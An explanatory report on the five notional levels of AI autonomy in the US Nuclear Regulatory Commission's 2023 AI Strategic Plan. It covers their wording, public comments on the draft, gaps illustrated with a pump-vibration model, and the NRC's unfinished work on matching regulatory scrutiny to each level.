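# Levels of AI autonomy in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's AI strategic plan

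## The NRC, its AI plan and the terms it uses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that regulates the civilian use of nuclear materials. Much of its work concerns power reactors, but it also regulates fuel plants and the radioactive sources used in hospitals and industry. An NRC press release (2026) lists its main tasks as licensing, inspection, making and enforcing regulations, and planning for incidents. The company that holds a power plant's licence, known as the licensee, runs the plant and is responsible for its safety.

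The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (NUREG-2261, May 2023) contains a short table of five "notional" levels of AI and autonomy. They run from NRC Level 0, where a plant uses no AI, to NRC Level 4, where an algorithm operates plant systems without human oversight. Higher levels rely less on people and so, according to the plan, "may require greater regulatory scrutiny". The plan does not specify how much more scrutiny, or what kind. Part of the answer is in much older rules on plant changes and safety equipment.

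### Why the NRC wrote an AI plan

NRC staff began preparing for AI in fiscal year 2021. They searched the agency's projects for work that involved AI, asked the industry about its plans through a notice in the Federal Register, and held public workshops in June, August and November 2021. They learned from the workshops that companies were already investigating and developing AI tools and could start deploying them soon. In February 2022 the agency issued a report on the AI tools then in use or under study for operating plants, and in July it released a draft of the plan for comment. Five members of the NRC's Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research prepared the final version (Dennis, Lalain and colleagues, 2023).

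The NRC expected that "within the next few years" a licensee, or an applicant with a new reactor design, might use AI in a way that needed its approval or oversight, and that some of the algorithms would be of kinds it had never reviewed. The plan therefore has five goals: to prepare for regulatory decisions about AI, to set up an internal organisation for reviewing AI applications, to strengthen partnerships at home and abroad, to build a workforce that knows AI, and to try AI out within the agency so that staff learn from it. The first goal is the main one, and the other four support it. The levels of autonomy also fall under the first goal, which called for the NRC to assess its existing rules and establish suitable requirements for "varying degrees of AI and autonomy".

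The plan contains no such requirements and could not impose them, because it is a NUREG, one of a series of technical and administrative reports by NRC staff and contractors. According to a notice at the front of the plan, binding requirements appear only in laws, NRC regulations, licences and orders, so licensees do not have to follow the table of levels.

### AI, automation and autonomy

Dennis and colleagues define AI as a machine-based system that is not limited to outcomes and situations fixed in advance. It can imitate the way people perceive, think, plan, learn, communicate or act physically. People set the objectives, and the system makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. Part of this wording comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The definition is wide enough to include machine learning, deep learning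 and natural language processing, and the plan also covers much of data science, meaning predictive modelling from data. The plan therefore covers both a model that forecasts when a pump will wear out and a system that controls a reactor.

According to the plan, all of these differ from ordinary software because an AI algorithm acquires patterns from training data instead of following specific instructions written by a programmer.

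AI does not always mean autonomy, because many uses of AI only help a person decide. Autonomy also differs from automation, which nuclear plants have had for decades. In the plan's usage, an automated system performs a specific task according to rules that people have fixed in advance. Dennis and colleagues give the example of the reactor protection system, which shuts a reactor down when a sensor reading, such as coolant pressure, passes a limit that engineers have set using a safety analysis. The system does this without waiting for an operator to agree.

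In an autonomous system, by contrast, training an algorithm on plant data determines both when the system acts and what it does. If a company gave the protective function to such a system, nobody would have specified a pressure at which the reactor must shut down. The algorithm would respond to some combination of readings that it had learned to associate with trouble, and it might lower the power instead of shutting down the reactor. A reviewer can check a fixed limit against the analysis behind it, but for the trained system the reviewer would have to judge the training data and how the algorithm behaves in conditions that the data did not include.

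By this definition, a system is autonomous only if both its actions and their timing come from training. The reactor protection system acts without a human but follows fixed rules, so it is automation. Elsewhere, the plan measures autonomy by how little a system relies on human intervention or oversight, and the table of levels uses that measure. The two criteria often agree in practice, but they can differ. If a trained algorithm chose when to take an action that a fixed rule prescribes, the system would meet the plan's definition of neither automation nor autonomy. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that automation and autonomy differ and promise "the appropriate level of regulatory scrutiny" for each, but they do not analyze mixed cases like this one.

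### How a change to a plant reaches the NRC

The NRC has no separate process for a licensee that wants to install an AI tool in an operating plant. Between June 2023 and October 2024, it examined its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and concluded that the existing framework was generally sufficient for AI, though more guidance might help in some areas. An AI tool therefore goes through the same process as a new pump or a revised procedure. Section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.59) governs such changes.

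The rule starts from the plant's final safety analysis report, in which the licensee describes the plant and analyses the accidents it must withstand. The licensee has to keep this report up to date. According to the text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code, a licensee may make a change without a licence amendment only if two conditions hold:

- the change does not require an amendment to the technical specifications, which are the operating limits and conditions written into the licence;
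- the change does not meet any of eight criteria in the rule.

Four of the criteria cover changes that would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the safety report already describes, the likelihood of a malfunction in important equipment, or the consequences of either. The other four cover accidents of a new type, malfunctions with a new result, changes to the design limits for the barriers that contain radioactive material, and departures from the safety report's methods of analysis.

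The licensee's own engineers apply this test. They first screen out changes that do not affect the functions and analyses in the safety report, then check the remaining changes against the eight criteria. If a change meets any one of them, the licensee must apply for a licence amendment under section 50.90 and obtain it before making the change.

If the change meets none of them, the licensee can proceed without the NRC's prior approval. According to inspection guidance from the NRC (2001), the licensee keeps a written evaluation explaining why it did not need that approval, and at least once every 24 months it sends the NRC a report that briefly describes each such change and summarizes the evaluation. An AI tool could therefore be in use for up to two years before it appears in a report, and a tool that the engineers screened out at the start need not appear in one at all.

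The criteria concern a system's effect on the accidents and equipment in the safety report. They do not mention AI or how much a system does without human help. Software that sorts maintenance requests would probably raise no difficulty. An algorithm that adjusts the flow of cooling water might, because it could fail in a way that the safety report does not cover. A high degree of autonomy would matter only to the extent that it made such a failure possible or more likely.

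The NRC is also changing the test itself. In June 2026 it issued *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation* (2026), a regulatory guide to evaluating plant changes using estimates of risk. A regulatory guide describes an approach that the staff find acceptable, and licensees may propose another. In July the NRC proposed to amend section 50.59 as part of a rule of more than 550 pages. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) highlights two amendments to the section. The first would let licensees use numerical risk results to show that an increase is no more than minimal. The second would let them change some methods of analysis that now need NRC review, provided they adopted an acceptable programme for verifying and validating those methods and dealing with their uncertainty.

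Both amendments would leave more judgement to the licensee, and the one on methods could matter for AI if a company wanted to use a trained model in its safety calculations. They were still proposals in late October 2026, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) reported that the NRC had finalised its first major change to reactor regulations under Executive Order 14300, a different rule on reusing test data from government reactor projects. The July proposal comes under the same order, which directs the agency to speed up licensing.

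### Safety-related equipment and the graded approach

The NRC also classifies plant equipment by whether it is safety-related. Under Part 50 of its regulations, *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, equipment is safety-related if the plant relies on it for one of three purposes during and after the events the plant is designed to withstand: to keep the reactor's coolant boundary intact, to shut the reactor down and hold it in a safe condition, or to prevent or limit accidents that could expose people off the site to serious doses of radiation. For example, the reactor protection system is safety-related, but a program that plans staff rotas is not.

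The NRC's long-standing minimum requirements for quality assurance apply to safety-related equipment. Some other equipment also matters to safety but doesn't meet the definition of safety-related, and a division into two classes leaves it out. Part 53, a newer set of rules meant to suit a wider range of reactor technologies, has a class for it. The copy of section 53.1550 on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations, lists three classes: safety-related, "non-safety-related but safety-significant", and non-safety-related. A licensee may not move equipment out of the safety-related class on its own authority under that section.

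Such classes are based on a graded approach, which means matching the depth of a review and the strength of the requirements to a system's importance to safety. The NRC's proposed July 2026 rule would offer licensees an alternative set of quality assurance criteria that uses a graded approach. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) describes a September proposal that would apply a graded approach to the requirements for earthquake design.

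Applying the idea to AI requires deciding what to grade by. Safety classes rank equipment by its importance to safety. The table in the 2023 plan mainly ranks AI by how much it does without people, so a system may rank high even if its job matters little to safety.

### The plan of September 2025

On 29 September 2025 the NRC released another AI strategic plan with a confusingly similar title. *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, by Scott Flanders, then the NRC's chief information officer and chief AI officer, sets out how the agency means to use AI in its own work. It describes how the agency will meet the requirements of a White House budget office memorandum on the federal government's use of AI, and it follows from Executive Order 14179 on American leadership in AI (NRC, 2025).

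Its three goals are to make NRC staff more productive, to prepare them to work with AI, and to build the data, infrastructure and skills this requires. The uses it lists include summarising meetings, drafting documents, preparing inspections and helping to review licence renewal applications. It gives licensees no guidance on using AI in a control room. Flanders mentions neither NUREG-2261 nor the five levels.

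It is unclear whether the 2025 plan replaced the 2023 one. The NRC's main web page on AI, *Artificial Intelligence*, dated 29 October 2026, presents the 2025 document as "the NRC's AI Strategic Plan" and does not list the 2023 plan, NUREG-2261. But NUREG-2261 was still on the NRC's website in August 2026, with no notice of withdrawal or replacement, and the fiscal years in its title run to September 2027. The agency's work on AI in the industry also continues, under a separate AI Project Plan. The 2025 plan does not use the autonomy levels, but the NRC has not withdrawn them, so they most likely remain as they were.

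### From "AI" to "super intelligence"

By November 2026 many NRC web pages used "super intelligence", or "SI", in place of "artificial intelligence". The change came from executive order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the older term (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order applied to all executive departments and agencies, but Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some still using "AI" in December.

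The NRC says on its October page that "AI" and "SI" refer to the same technologies and systems unless it indicates otherwise. Outside government, "superintelligence" typically means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, so it would be a misleading name for software that forecasts pump wear. "AI" is the clearer term, and the 2023 plan uses it. The NRC has not settled on either term. Its page on AI in the nuclear industry, dated 5 November 2026, has both an "Artificial Intelligence Project Plan" and an "SI Project Plan".

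## The five levels: wording, disputes and gaps

The table's full title is "Notional AI and Autonomy Levels in Commercial Nuclear Activities". For each level, the NRC's 2023 plan gives a name, a phrase about who makes the decisions, and a description of possible uses. In terms of who decides, who acts and what the AI could affect, the rows are as follows:

| NRC Level | Name | Who decides | Who acts | Could the AI affect safety, security or control? |
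|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI not used | Not stated | Not stated | There is no AI |
| 1 | Insight | A person, with help from a machine | Not stated | No |
| 2 | Collaboration | A person, after vetting an algorithm's recommendation | A person | Yes |
| 3 | Operation | An algorithm, under human oversight | The algorithm | Yes |
| 4 | Fully autonomous | An algorithm, without human oversight | The algorithm | Yes |

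NRC Level 1 covers optimisation, guidance for operations and the automation of business processes, provided the AI "would not affect plant safety/security and control". At Levels 2 to 4, the AI "could" affect them. NRC Level 4 also includes "intelligent adaptation", a phrase that appears in no other row.

The table does not explain how a machine that "assists" human decisions (NRC Level 1) differs from one that "augments" them (NRC Level 2). The phrase "safety/security and control" is also ambiguous, because an AI might affect some of these but not others. For example, an AI that adjusts the steam turbine to get more electricity from the same reactor affects control of the plant but may not affect safety. The cautious reading is that affecting any one of the three is enough to take a system out of NRC Level 1.

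### From four levels to five

The NRC's draft of the plan, released in July 2022, had only four levels, starting at NRC Level 1. Nextgov's *Regulatory Agency Issues First Document Addressing AI in Nuclear Operations*, a news report from that month, also describes a scale from 1 to 4. NRC staff added NRC Level 0 to the final version, dated 31 May 2023. The only change they made to the other four rows was to put a hyphen in "decisionmaking".

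In a Federal Register notice, the NRC (2022) invited comments on the draft until 19 August 2022 and announced an online meeting for 3 August. The NRC's *Draft Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan Comment Resolution Matrix* lists 105 comments with the staff's replies. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US nuclear industry's trade association, made 33 of them, though some repeat in writing what its representative had said at the meeting.

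In the 105 comments, no one asked for a level without AI, and the staff did not explain in their replies why they added one. The most likely reason is that the scale needed a baseline and a place for ordinary automation, which the draft table lacked. *AI Characteristics for Regulatory Consideration* (Dennis, 2023), a set of slides for an NRC workshop that September, shows a range of AI autonomy that starts at "Automation with No AI Utilized". This fits that explanation but does not prove it.

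The comments did not change the wording of any level. Several of them did change the text around the table.

### A pump-vibration model at each level

To compare the steps, suppose a plant has a pump that sends cooling water to equipment important to safety, and sensors that measure the vibration of the pump's bearings. The vibration changes as the bearings wear. The company trains a model on years of readings and repair records to forecast when a bearing will fail.

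- At NRC Level 0 the company does not use the model. An alarm sounds when vibration passes a fixed limit, and technicians inspect the pump on a fixed schedule.
- At NRC Level 1 the stores department uses the forecast to decide when to order spare bearings. The alarm and the inspections stay the same, so a poor forecast should only cost money.
- At NRC Level 2 the model recommends skipping the next inspection because the bearing looks healthy. An engineer studies the readings, agrees and changes the schedule. If both are wrong, the pump could fail when the plant needs it.
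- At NRC Level 3 the model itself switches the cooling from a worn pump to a standby pump. An operator watches and can switch it back.
- At NRC Level 4 the model runs both pumps and decides when each one rests. It also retrains itself on new readings as the bearings age, and nobody supervises it.

The company could go from NRC Level 1 to NRC Level 2 without changing the model's code. At both levels the model gives its output to a person, who decides, but at NRC Level 1 only a purchase depends on the output, while at NRC Level 2 an inspection does. From NRC Level 2 to NRC Level 4, the possible harm stays much the same, since a wrong output could still leave the plant without cooling water, but the person's role changes. The engineer makes the decision at NRC Level 2, the operator only supervises at NRC Level 3, and nobody does either at NRC Level 4.

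### Two variables on one scale

The table therefore mixes two variables: whether the AI could affect safety, and who decides. Separating them gives six combinations, and the NRC's levels cover only four:

| | The AI could not affect safety, security or control | The AI could affect them |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides | NRC Level 1 | NRC Level 2 |
| An algorithm decides and a person supervises | No clear level | NRC Level 3 |
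| An algorithm decides and nobody supervises | No clear level | NRC Level 4 |

The plan gives higher levels more scrutiny because they rely less on people. Dennis presented the table the same way, with the labels "Human Involvement" and "Machine Independence" beside it. Reliance on people falls from NRC Level 2 upwards, but people may have to do more at NRC Level 2 than at NRC Level 1, because someone must vet each recommendation and the row for NRC Level 1 has no such condition. The better reason for extra scrutiny when moving from NRC Level 1 to NRC Level 2 is that a mistake could do more harm.

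The combinations without a clear level are plausible. For example, an AI that controls the heating in a plant's office building might decide and act without supervision, which matches the name and short phrase for NRC Level 4. But the full description of NRC Level 4 covers only systems that could affect safety, security or control, and the office heating could not affect any of these. NRC Level 1 fits on that point, but its short phrase is about human decisions.

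NRC Level 1 is probably the better fit, because "business process automation" suggests that the staff expected some software at that level to act by itself. This placement also makes sense because a nuclear regulator has little reason to examine office heating. But NRC Level 1 would then include both software that only advises and software that acts alone, so readers could not tell how autonomous a system is from its Level 1 rating.

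Companies are likely to try such low-risk uses first. In its comments to the NRC, NEI reported that operating plants wanted to gain experience with AI in business systems and in the "balance of plant" (the turbine, the generator and other equipment outside the reactor systems). Some of these tools might well act without a person's approval, and for those on the turbine it would also be unclear what "control" means.

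The table also does not measure how badly an AI could affect safety. A model that advises operators on what to do after a loss of cooling is at NRC Level 2, because people vet its advice and carry it out. A model that runs a minor valve by itself, with a slight effect on safety, is at NRC Level 4. By the plan's reasoning, the valve model might need closer scrutiny, although bad advice during an accident could do far more damage.

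James Slider of NEI raised a related objection in 2022. He pointed out that the table implied a single criterion, the level of autonomy, and argued that the NRC might need several to decide how involved to be. His example was an AI at one of the lower levels that does "forward-looking modeling", which might need a closer review than the table suggests for that level. He also asked the NRC to set out its own role at each of the four levels then in the draft.

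The staff agreed with him about the criteria and changed the plan. They described the table as a "high-level characterization, focused on the attribute of autonomy", and added that the levels might evolve. In the final text they promised to consider "the multiple criteria necessary" to determine the right regulatory involvement for each level. They did not name the criteria or set out the NRC's role at each level, which they left to later work.

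The new sentence only partly answers the objection, because it still ties the appropriate degree of involvement to the level. If two systems at NRC Level 2 differ greatly in the harm they could cause, a single degree of involvement will not suit both. The September 2023 slides came closer to what Slider had asked for. Dennis called the table a "starting point" and listed eight characteristics that might affect regulatory decisions, with safety significance and AI autonomy as separate items. A chart from 2024 puts the consequences of failure on a separate axis.

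X-energy, a reactor developer, raised a different objection, about the value of human oversight itself. Ian Davis of X-energy said that an industry body regularly publishes reports on events that operators caused, and that companies might use AI to prevent such events by taking people partly out of the process. The NRC would then have to judge whether to trust the person or the AI more. His colleague Clevin Canales asked how the staff would make that comparison at NRC Levels 3 and 4, "given that neither can be perfect".

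The NRC replied that it would consider trustworthiness in its later work, and it did not change the plan. The X-energy comments show that the levels do not rank systems by danger. The comments are consistent with the claim that higher levels may need more scrutiny, because a system can need a thorough review and still turn out safer than the people it replaces.

### Automation without AI

NRC Level 0 includes both a valve that an operator turns by hand and the reactor protection system, which is highly autonomous in the everyday sense, because neither contains AI. The human role at this level can therefore range from complete to absent. A plant that replaced some fixed automation with an AI adviser could move up the scale while relying more on people.

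Equipment at NRC Level 0 can still be strictly regulated. The protection system has to meet the requirements for safety-related equipment, while an AI at NRC Level 1 might need no review. The plan's remark about greater scrutiny applies only to scrutiny "of the AI system", so the levels don't show how strictly the NRC regulates equipment in general.

At the August 2022 meeting, Ross Moore of Oklo, a company that develops small reactors, said the draft's top level, "machine decision making with no human intervention", seemed to blend automation with AI. An automated process can control a machine without any AI, and the NRC already had rules for automation. He asked whether the plan could separate automation from AI.

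The staff partly agreed. They accepted that automation and AI are different, but replied that NRC Level 4 specifically describes AI and that a footnote already explained the distinction. They made no change. Their reading is correct, because the full description of NRC Level 4 begins "Fully autonomous AI". Moore's complaint is also fair, because the short phrase next to the level's name fits the protection system. When he spoke, the table also had no NRC Level 0 for such a system.

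The confusion continued after the final plan came out. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) describes the NRC's table as a "typology of automation", although automation without AI belongs only at its lowest level. The paper also treats the plan as the most significant guidance on AI governance in the nuclear sector, but NRC staff had stressed in their replies to comments that the plan was not guidance to licensees or applicants.

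Taking people out of a process can worry the public even when no AI is involved. Dan Solitz, a member of the public at the meeting, recalled a particle board factory where operators checked that a press was clear before they closed it. Another factory saved time by letting electrical relays close the press. Those relays would be at NRC Level 0, but watching them close the press made him "very nervous".

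Solitz then asked whether the NRC had something similar in mind for reactors, such as a system that calculates how much fuel the reactor has used and withdraws the control rods to compensate. Control rods absorb neutrons, so withdrawing them raises the reactor's power. The NRC answered in general terms that it was preparing for possible future uses. Under the plan's definitions, such a system would be at NRC Level 0 if it used a fixed formula and at NRC Level 3 or 4 if it used a trained algorithm.

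The pump example shows how large this jump can be. If a fixed vibration limit triggers the switch to the standby pump without human supervision, the system is at NRC Level 0. If a trained model triggers the same switch, also unsupervised, the system is at Level 4, or close to it.

The trained model is harder to predict, which is a good reason to treat the two differently. But the plan's reason for extra scrutiny at higher levels is the lack of human involvement.

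The staff did move this boundary after one comment. In its draft, the NRC had counted robotic process automation as a kind of AI in a diagram of the plan's scope. This software repeats office tasks, such as copying figures from one form to another. Chetin Durak of DataRobot, an AI software company, objected that it follows rules a person has to define first and makes no predictions. The staff agreed and removed it from the diagram. Such software now belongs at NRC Level 0 unless it also contains a trained model.

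### The word "could"

The border between NRC Levels 1 and 2 depends on whether an AI "could" affect safety, and almost anything in a nuclear plant could. Bradley Fox of NuclearN, which makes AI software for nuclear plants, made this point at the August 2022 meeting. He said his company already had a product running at NRC Level 1, but one could "theoretically make a case" that many existing systems affect safety, even search algorithms. He also gave the example of AI in the corrective action programme, through which a plant records and fixes problems. He remembered from his years in engineering that inspectors and others read "could" in very different ways, which had led to extra evaluations and discussions.

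The forecast for ordering spare bearings has the same problem. If the forecast is too optimistic, the stores department orders late, and the pump may be out of service for longer while technicians wait for the part. During that time the plant has less cooling equipment in reserve, so the forecast has affected safety, though only through a chain of unlikely events. The table does not specify how likely or how direct an effect must be to count.

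Several criteria in 10 CFR 50.59, the rule on plant changes, are met only by "more than a minimal increase" in a risk. That phrase also leaves room for argument, but it is better than "could" because it excludes trivial effects.

NEI made the same complaint in writing and asked for something more specific than "could" in the descriptions of NRC Levels 2 to 4. The staff agreed with Fox that clear guidance would help and pointed to the new sentence about multiple criteria, but they disagreed with NEI. They kept "could", explaining that they were not yet able to judge which uses of AI would need approval and so had chosen to emphasise the potential to affect safety.

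This was a reasonable position for a planning document in 2023, and a precise threshold might have been wrong. But the table's vagueness makes it harder for companies and the NRC to agree on a tool's level. Slider told the NRC that companies were unlikely to attempt AI uses that needed its review until it had issued clear guidance. If so, companies have a motive to argue that a tool belongs at NRC Level 1. The level would not determine whether the tool needs approval, but it could affect what each side expects.

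### AI that helps to design equipment

All the examples so far concern AI used in a plant. Brian Golchert of Westinghouse, which designs reactors and makes nuclear fuel, asked about AI used at the design stage. His company was considering using optimisation algorithms to design new products or improve existing ones, and would then test the results by traditional methods. He said that in the past a company submitted its drawing, its test and the test results, and he asked whether it would now have to submit the AI as well. In his view, it "doesn't matter how I got to that point" if the finished design passes.

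Because of this comment, the final plan refers to AI "for the design and operation of nuclear facilities", where the draft had mentioned neither design nor operation. The NRC did not settle Golchert's question, replying only that when it developed its regulatory framework, it would consider whether companies need to submit such AI. In September 2023 Dennis still listed the distinction between AI for reactor design and AI for autonomous control as a subject for future work.

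It is also unclear where a design tool belongs in the table. Golchert put his at NRC Level 1. But a poor fuel assembly design could affect safety, and then NRC Level 2 fits better, with the algorithm recommending a shape and engineers vetting it. His argument is strongest if the tests cover every condition the product will meet. If they do not, how the algorithm arrived at the design may matter, because it may have exploited a weakness in the reactor model that the tests also miss.

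### Models that change after approval

The remaining gap is that the table bases a system's level on what it does at one moment, but a model's performance can change after installation. Tyler Cody of the Virginia Tech National Security Institute raised this at the August meeting. He cited the "no free lunch" theorems of statistical learning theory, which imply that no single model can be the best for all conditions. A model that fits the conditions in its training data well will tend to fit worse when those conditions change. Cody therefore argued that testing a model only before installation is not enough, and that updating models will be "the rule, not the exception".

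The change may begin outside the model, as in Cody's example of a technician who tightens a part somewhere in the plant. In the pump, new bearings from another supplier might vibrate differently when healthy, and the model could wrongly classify this as wear. Cody suggested that, besides the level of autonomy, the NRC should consider whether a system's surroundings change, whether the model keeps learning while in use, and whether the rules for altering equipment should be linked to the rules for the AI.

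Cody also criticised the usual practice of testing a model on data set aside from the developers' own dataset. This data comes from the same conditions as the training data, so a good result does not show that the model will work under other conditions. Testing the model alone can also miss effects that arise only when it runs as part of a larger system. He recommended that every AI application have a plan for testing and maintenance throughout its life, whatever else the NRC might require.

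Edward Chen, who commented as a member of the public, set out three ways to manage a model in a plant whose physics changes as the reactor ages:

- The company can lock the model, so that a reviewer can check it once and know that it will stay the same. Chen thought that any such model would eventually become useless.
- The company can test and release updated versions from time to time. Operators may then find that a new version contradicts an old one and not know which to trust.
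- The model can learn continuously. Chen called this "incredibly dangerous", because it is nearly impossible to write limits that keep such a model behaving as intended.

The NRC accepted that all three were possible but did not agree that a locked model always becomes irrelevant. The agency had never reviewed an application for an AI that learns continuously.

These comments led to the largest addition to the plan. The draft had listed a few research subjects, such as explainability, bias and security. In the final version, the staff replaced that list with a second table, which contains 15 technical considerations. The new entries include "domain adaptation" (adjusting a model to new conditions), "data drift" (gradual change in the data a model receives), model maintenance, and the decline of a model's performance in use. The plan does not state an order for the entries or connect them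 to the autonomy levels.

Only the highest level, NRC Level 4, takes account of adaptation, by including "intelligent adaptation". A vibration model that retrains itself every night but only helps the stores department is therefore at NRC Level 1, the same level it would have if it never changed. No level fully describes a locked model that runs the pumps without supervision, because it does not adapt as NRC Level 4 requires and lacks the human oversight that NRC Level 3 requires. NRC Level 4 is the closer fit, since the lack of oversight matters more than the lack of adaptation.

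In the September 2023 slides, Dennis also separated this variable, using a "model lifecycle" characteristic that ranges from a frozen model to one that updates continuously, but gave a new definition of autonomy. In the 2023 plan, a system is autonomous if training determines when it acts and what it does. In the slides, an autonomous system can respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated before its installation, and can compensate for failures without outside help. A locked model that starts one standby pump in response to one learned vibration pattern may be autonomous under the plan's definition, but probably is not under the definition in the slides.

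## How the NRC planned to match scrutiny to each level

According to the 2023 plan, higher levels "may require greater regulatory scrutiny". A company can't tell from this whether a system at NRC Level 3 would face the same review as one at NRC Level 2, a somewhat longer one, or a different kind of review.

Suppose the company with the pump-vibration model wants to move it from NRC Level 2 to NRC Level 3, so that the model switches the cooling to the standby pump by itself. The company would want to know how deeply the NRC would review the change, for example whether reviewers would read a summary of the test results or examine the training data. It would also want to know what evidence to collect. A year of running the model alongside the operators might be enough, or the NRC might expect proof that the model can never stop both pumps at once. The company would also need to know whether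 it could make the change on its own authority or had to apply for a licence amendment.

The plan specifies none of this for any level, and the staff's promise to consider multiple criteria did not supply the missing details. Section 50.59 determines the approval route regardless of the autonomy level.

### Task 1.5 of the AI Project Plan

The staff scheduled the missing work of matching scrutiny to autonomy in the NRC's *Project Plan for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, usually called the AI Project Plan, which divides the strategic plan's five goals into tasks with dates. Under Task 1.5, "Develop Regulatory Framework for AI-Enabled Autonomous Nuclear Operations", a contractor would write a report on the "technical basis for regulatory rigor" at different levels of autonomous operation. A technical basis is the engineering reasoning and evidence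 that justify a requirement. The NRC would then use the report to write any guidance or regulations it found necessary.

The framework was to cover levels of autonomy, plant staffing plans and remote reactor operation. The NRC's advanced reactor and rulemaking staff would work closely on it, which suggests that the agency was thinking more about new designs than about plants already running.

The federal fiscal year starts on 1 October, so the planned dates were as follows:

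| Step in Task 1.5 | Planned start | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Place the contract | January–March 2025 | July–September 2025 |
| Contractor's draft report | July–September 2025 | April–June 2026 |
| Contractor's final report | April–June 2026 | October–December 2026 |
| New guidance or regulations, as needed | No date | No date |

On this schedule, the levels would have gone more than three and a half years without a technical basis. The staff also warned that their dates were uncertain, particularly for fiscal years 2026 and 2027, when most of Task 1.5 was scheduled. They thought the guidance and any regulations might not be ready before the strategic plan ended in September 2027. Even if the NRC kept to its schedule, a company that applied in early 2027 would probably have a contractor's report to consult but no NRC position based on it.

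The task was also narrower than the table of levels because it concerned autonomous operation, which fits NRC Levels 3 and 4 but not a model that advises a maintenance engineer. For AI in general, the staff had planned Task 1.3, a framework for evaluating safety and security, with a contractor's final report due by September 2025. They meant to develop the two together. In both tasks they referred to the strategic plan's list of 15 technical considerations but not to its table of levels, so the contractor might have graded scrutiny on some other scale of autonomy.

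It is unclear whether the NRC placed the contract for Task 1.5, altered the task or dropped it. The agency had revised the AI Project Plan by November 2024, when Taylor Lamb, an NRC data scientist, cited Revision 1 in a memo about that year's AI workshop. In November 2025 the NRC published a web page that included "further develop the regulatory framework" for AI among its aims for the next 12 months, without mentioning levels of autonomy. By October 2026 it had removed the list of aims from the page. Neither version shows what happened to the task, but that is weak evidence that work stopped, because a contractor's draft can stay inside an agency for months and the final report was not due until the end of December 2026.

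### What the gap assessment found about autonomy

For the first task in the AI Project Plan, the NRC hired the Southwest Research Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Texas, to check whether the agency's regulations and regulatory guides allowed for the use of AI. The institute's final report came out in October 2024, about a month after the planned date. The review led the NRC to call its framework generally sufficient.

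According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, the institute asked whether companies could use AI within each guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow this, and whether it gave adequate guidance for evaluating the AI. The institute found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories. Several of these categories depend on how much a system does without people.

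The most direct conflict is with guides that refer to an operator or technician taking an action or performing a task. If a guide called for an operator to start the standby pump, the company could follow it while using the pump model at NRC Level 2, where a person acts on the model's recommendation. At Level 3, the model would start the pump, and the company would have to explain why it departed from the guide.

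The same problem affects guides on periodic testing, monitoring and reporting, which form the largest category. They are generally written as if a person carries out the test or takes the reading. Companies may well want to automate this routine work early, so an AI could conflict with a guide long before anyone proposes letting it run a reactor.

Guides on control-room habitability describe ways to keep radiation low, the air clean and the oxygen sufficient, so that operators can stay at their posts during an accident. A fully autonomous plant might have nobody in the control room. The institute suggested that the guidance could then concentrate on protecting equipment, which the existing methods generally do already. In this case, more autonomy could remove a reason for a requirement, a possibility that the plan's sentence about greater scrutiny does not account for.

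The institute also expected any AI in a safety system to be fully tested before a plant starts up, including for what happens when the software malfunctions. It wanted such systems to recognise input that differs greatly from the data used in development, detect abnormal output and stop errors from spreading. These recommendations were not tied to a level, but they would matter more at higher levels, where people do less. An engineer at NRC Level 2 might notice and ignore absurd advice from the AI, whereas at NRC Level 4 the system's own checks might be all that prevented an error from affecting the pumps.

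Two questions about operators remained open: whether their training should cover only the controls that people still operate, and whether an AI system should have a switch for handing control back to them in special circumstances. Operators who rarely use a control may be out of practice when the AI hands it over, so a company deciding on the switch would also need to decide on the training.

The institute found that most regulatory requirements specify only that an action must be completed, not that a person must have a role in it. In principle, an AI at NRC Level 4 could therefore satisfy many of these requirements as well as an operator could. This supports the NRC's conclusion that the framework can accommodate AI, but it also means that a reviewer relying on those requirements would have no reason to examine a system more closely just because nobody supervises it.

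*Status Report on Regulatory Criteria*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, similarly finds that the current framework "does not explicitly address AI or autonomous control". But AI has to run on a digital platform, and existing requirements for plant instrumentation apply to that platform. A company that put the pump model in charge of the pumps would therefore face established requirements for the equipment running the model, but those requirements would not settle how much autonomy the model should have.

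### What the working group recommended

An NRC working group then considered what to do about the gaps. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, presented its conclusions at the agency's AI workshop on 24 September 2025. The group had started from six recommendations by the Southwest Research Institute. Four of them called for new guidance, on the following subjects:

- the quality of data for machine learning;
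- systematic testing and documentation that cover rare events;
- fail-safe design and the detection of faults in safety systems;
- testing and documentation for computations and predictions.

The institute also recommended a pilot programme to evaluate AI that the industry was likely to use, and a study of other federal agencies' work. Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*, the memo that cites Revision 1, names the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Aviation Administration as possible models. None of the six recommendations was to set requirements for each level of autonomy.

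The working group discussed nine ways to provide guidance and preferred five. Two were a NUREG, like the 2023 plan, and a research information letter, which the NRC's research office uses to pass technical findings to other offices. The other three were a desk guide for staff, a single regulatory guide for all AI, and interim staff guidance, which reviewers use until something more permanent exists.

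The group ranked four options lowest: revising the existing guides one by one, relying on standards from professional bodies, changing nothing, and starting a new rulemaking. The standards were a poor fit because they did not readily address the gaps the institute had found. The group based its ranking on the uses of AI then known in the industry and on how mature the technology was there.

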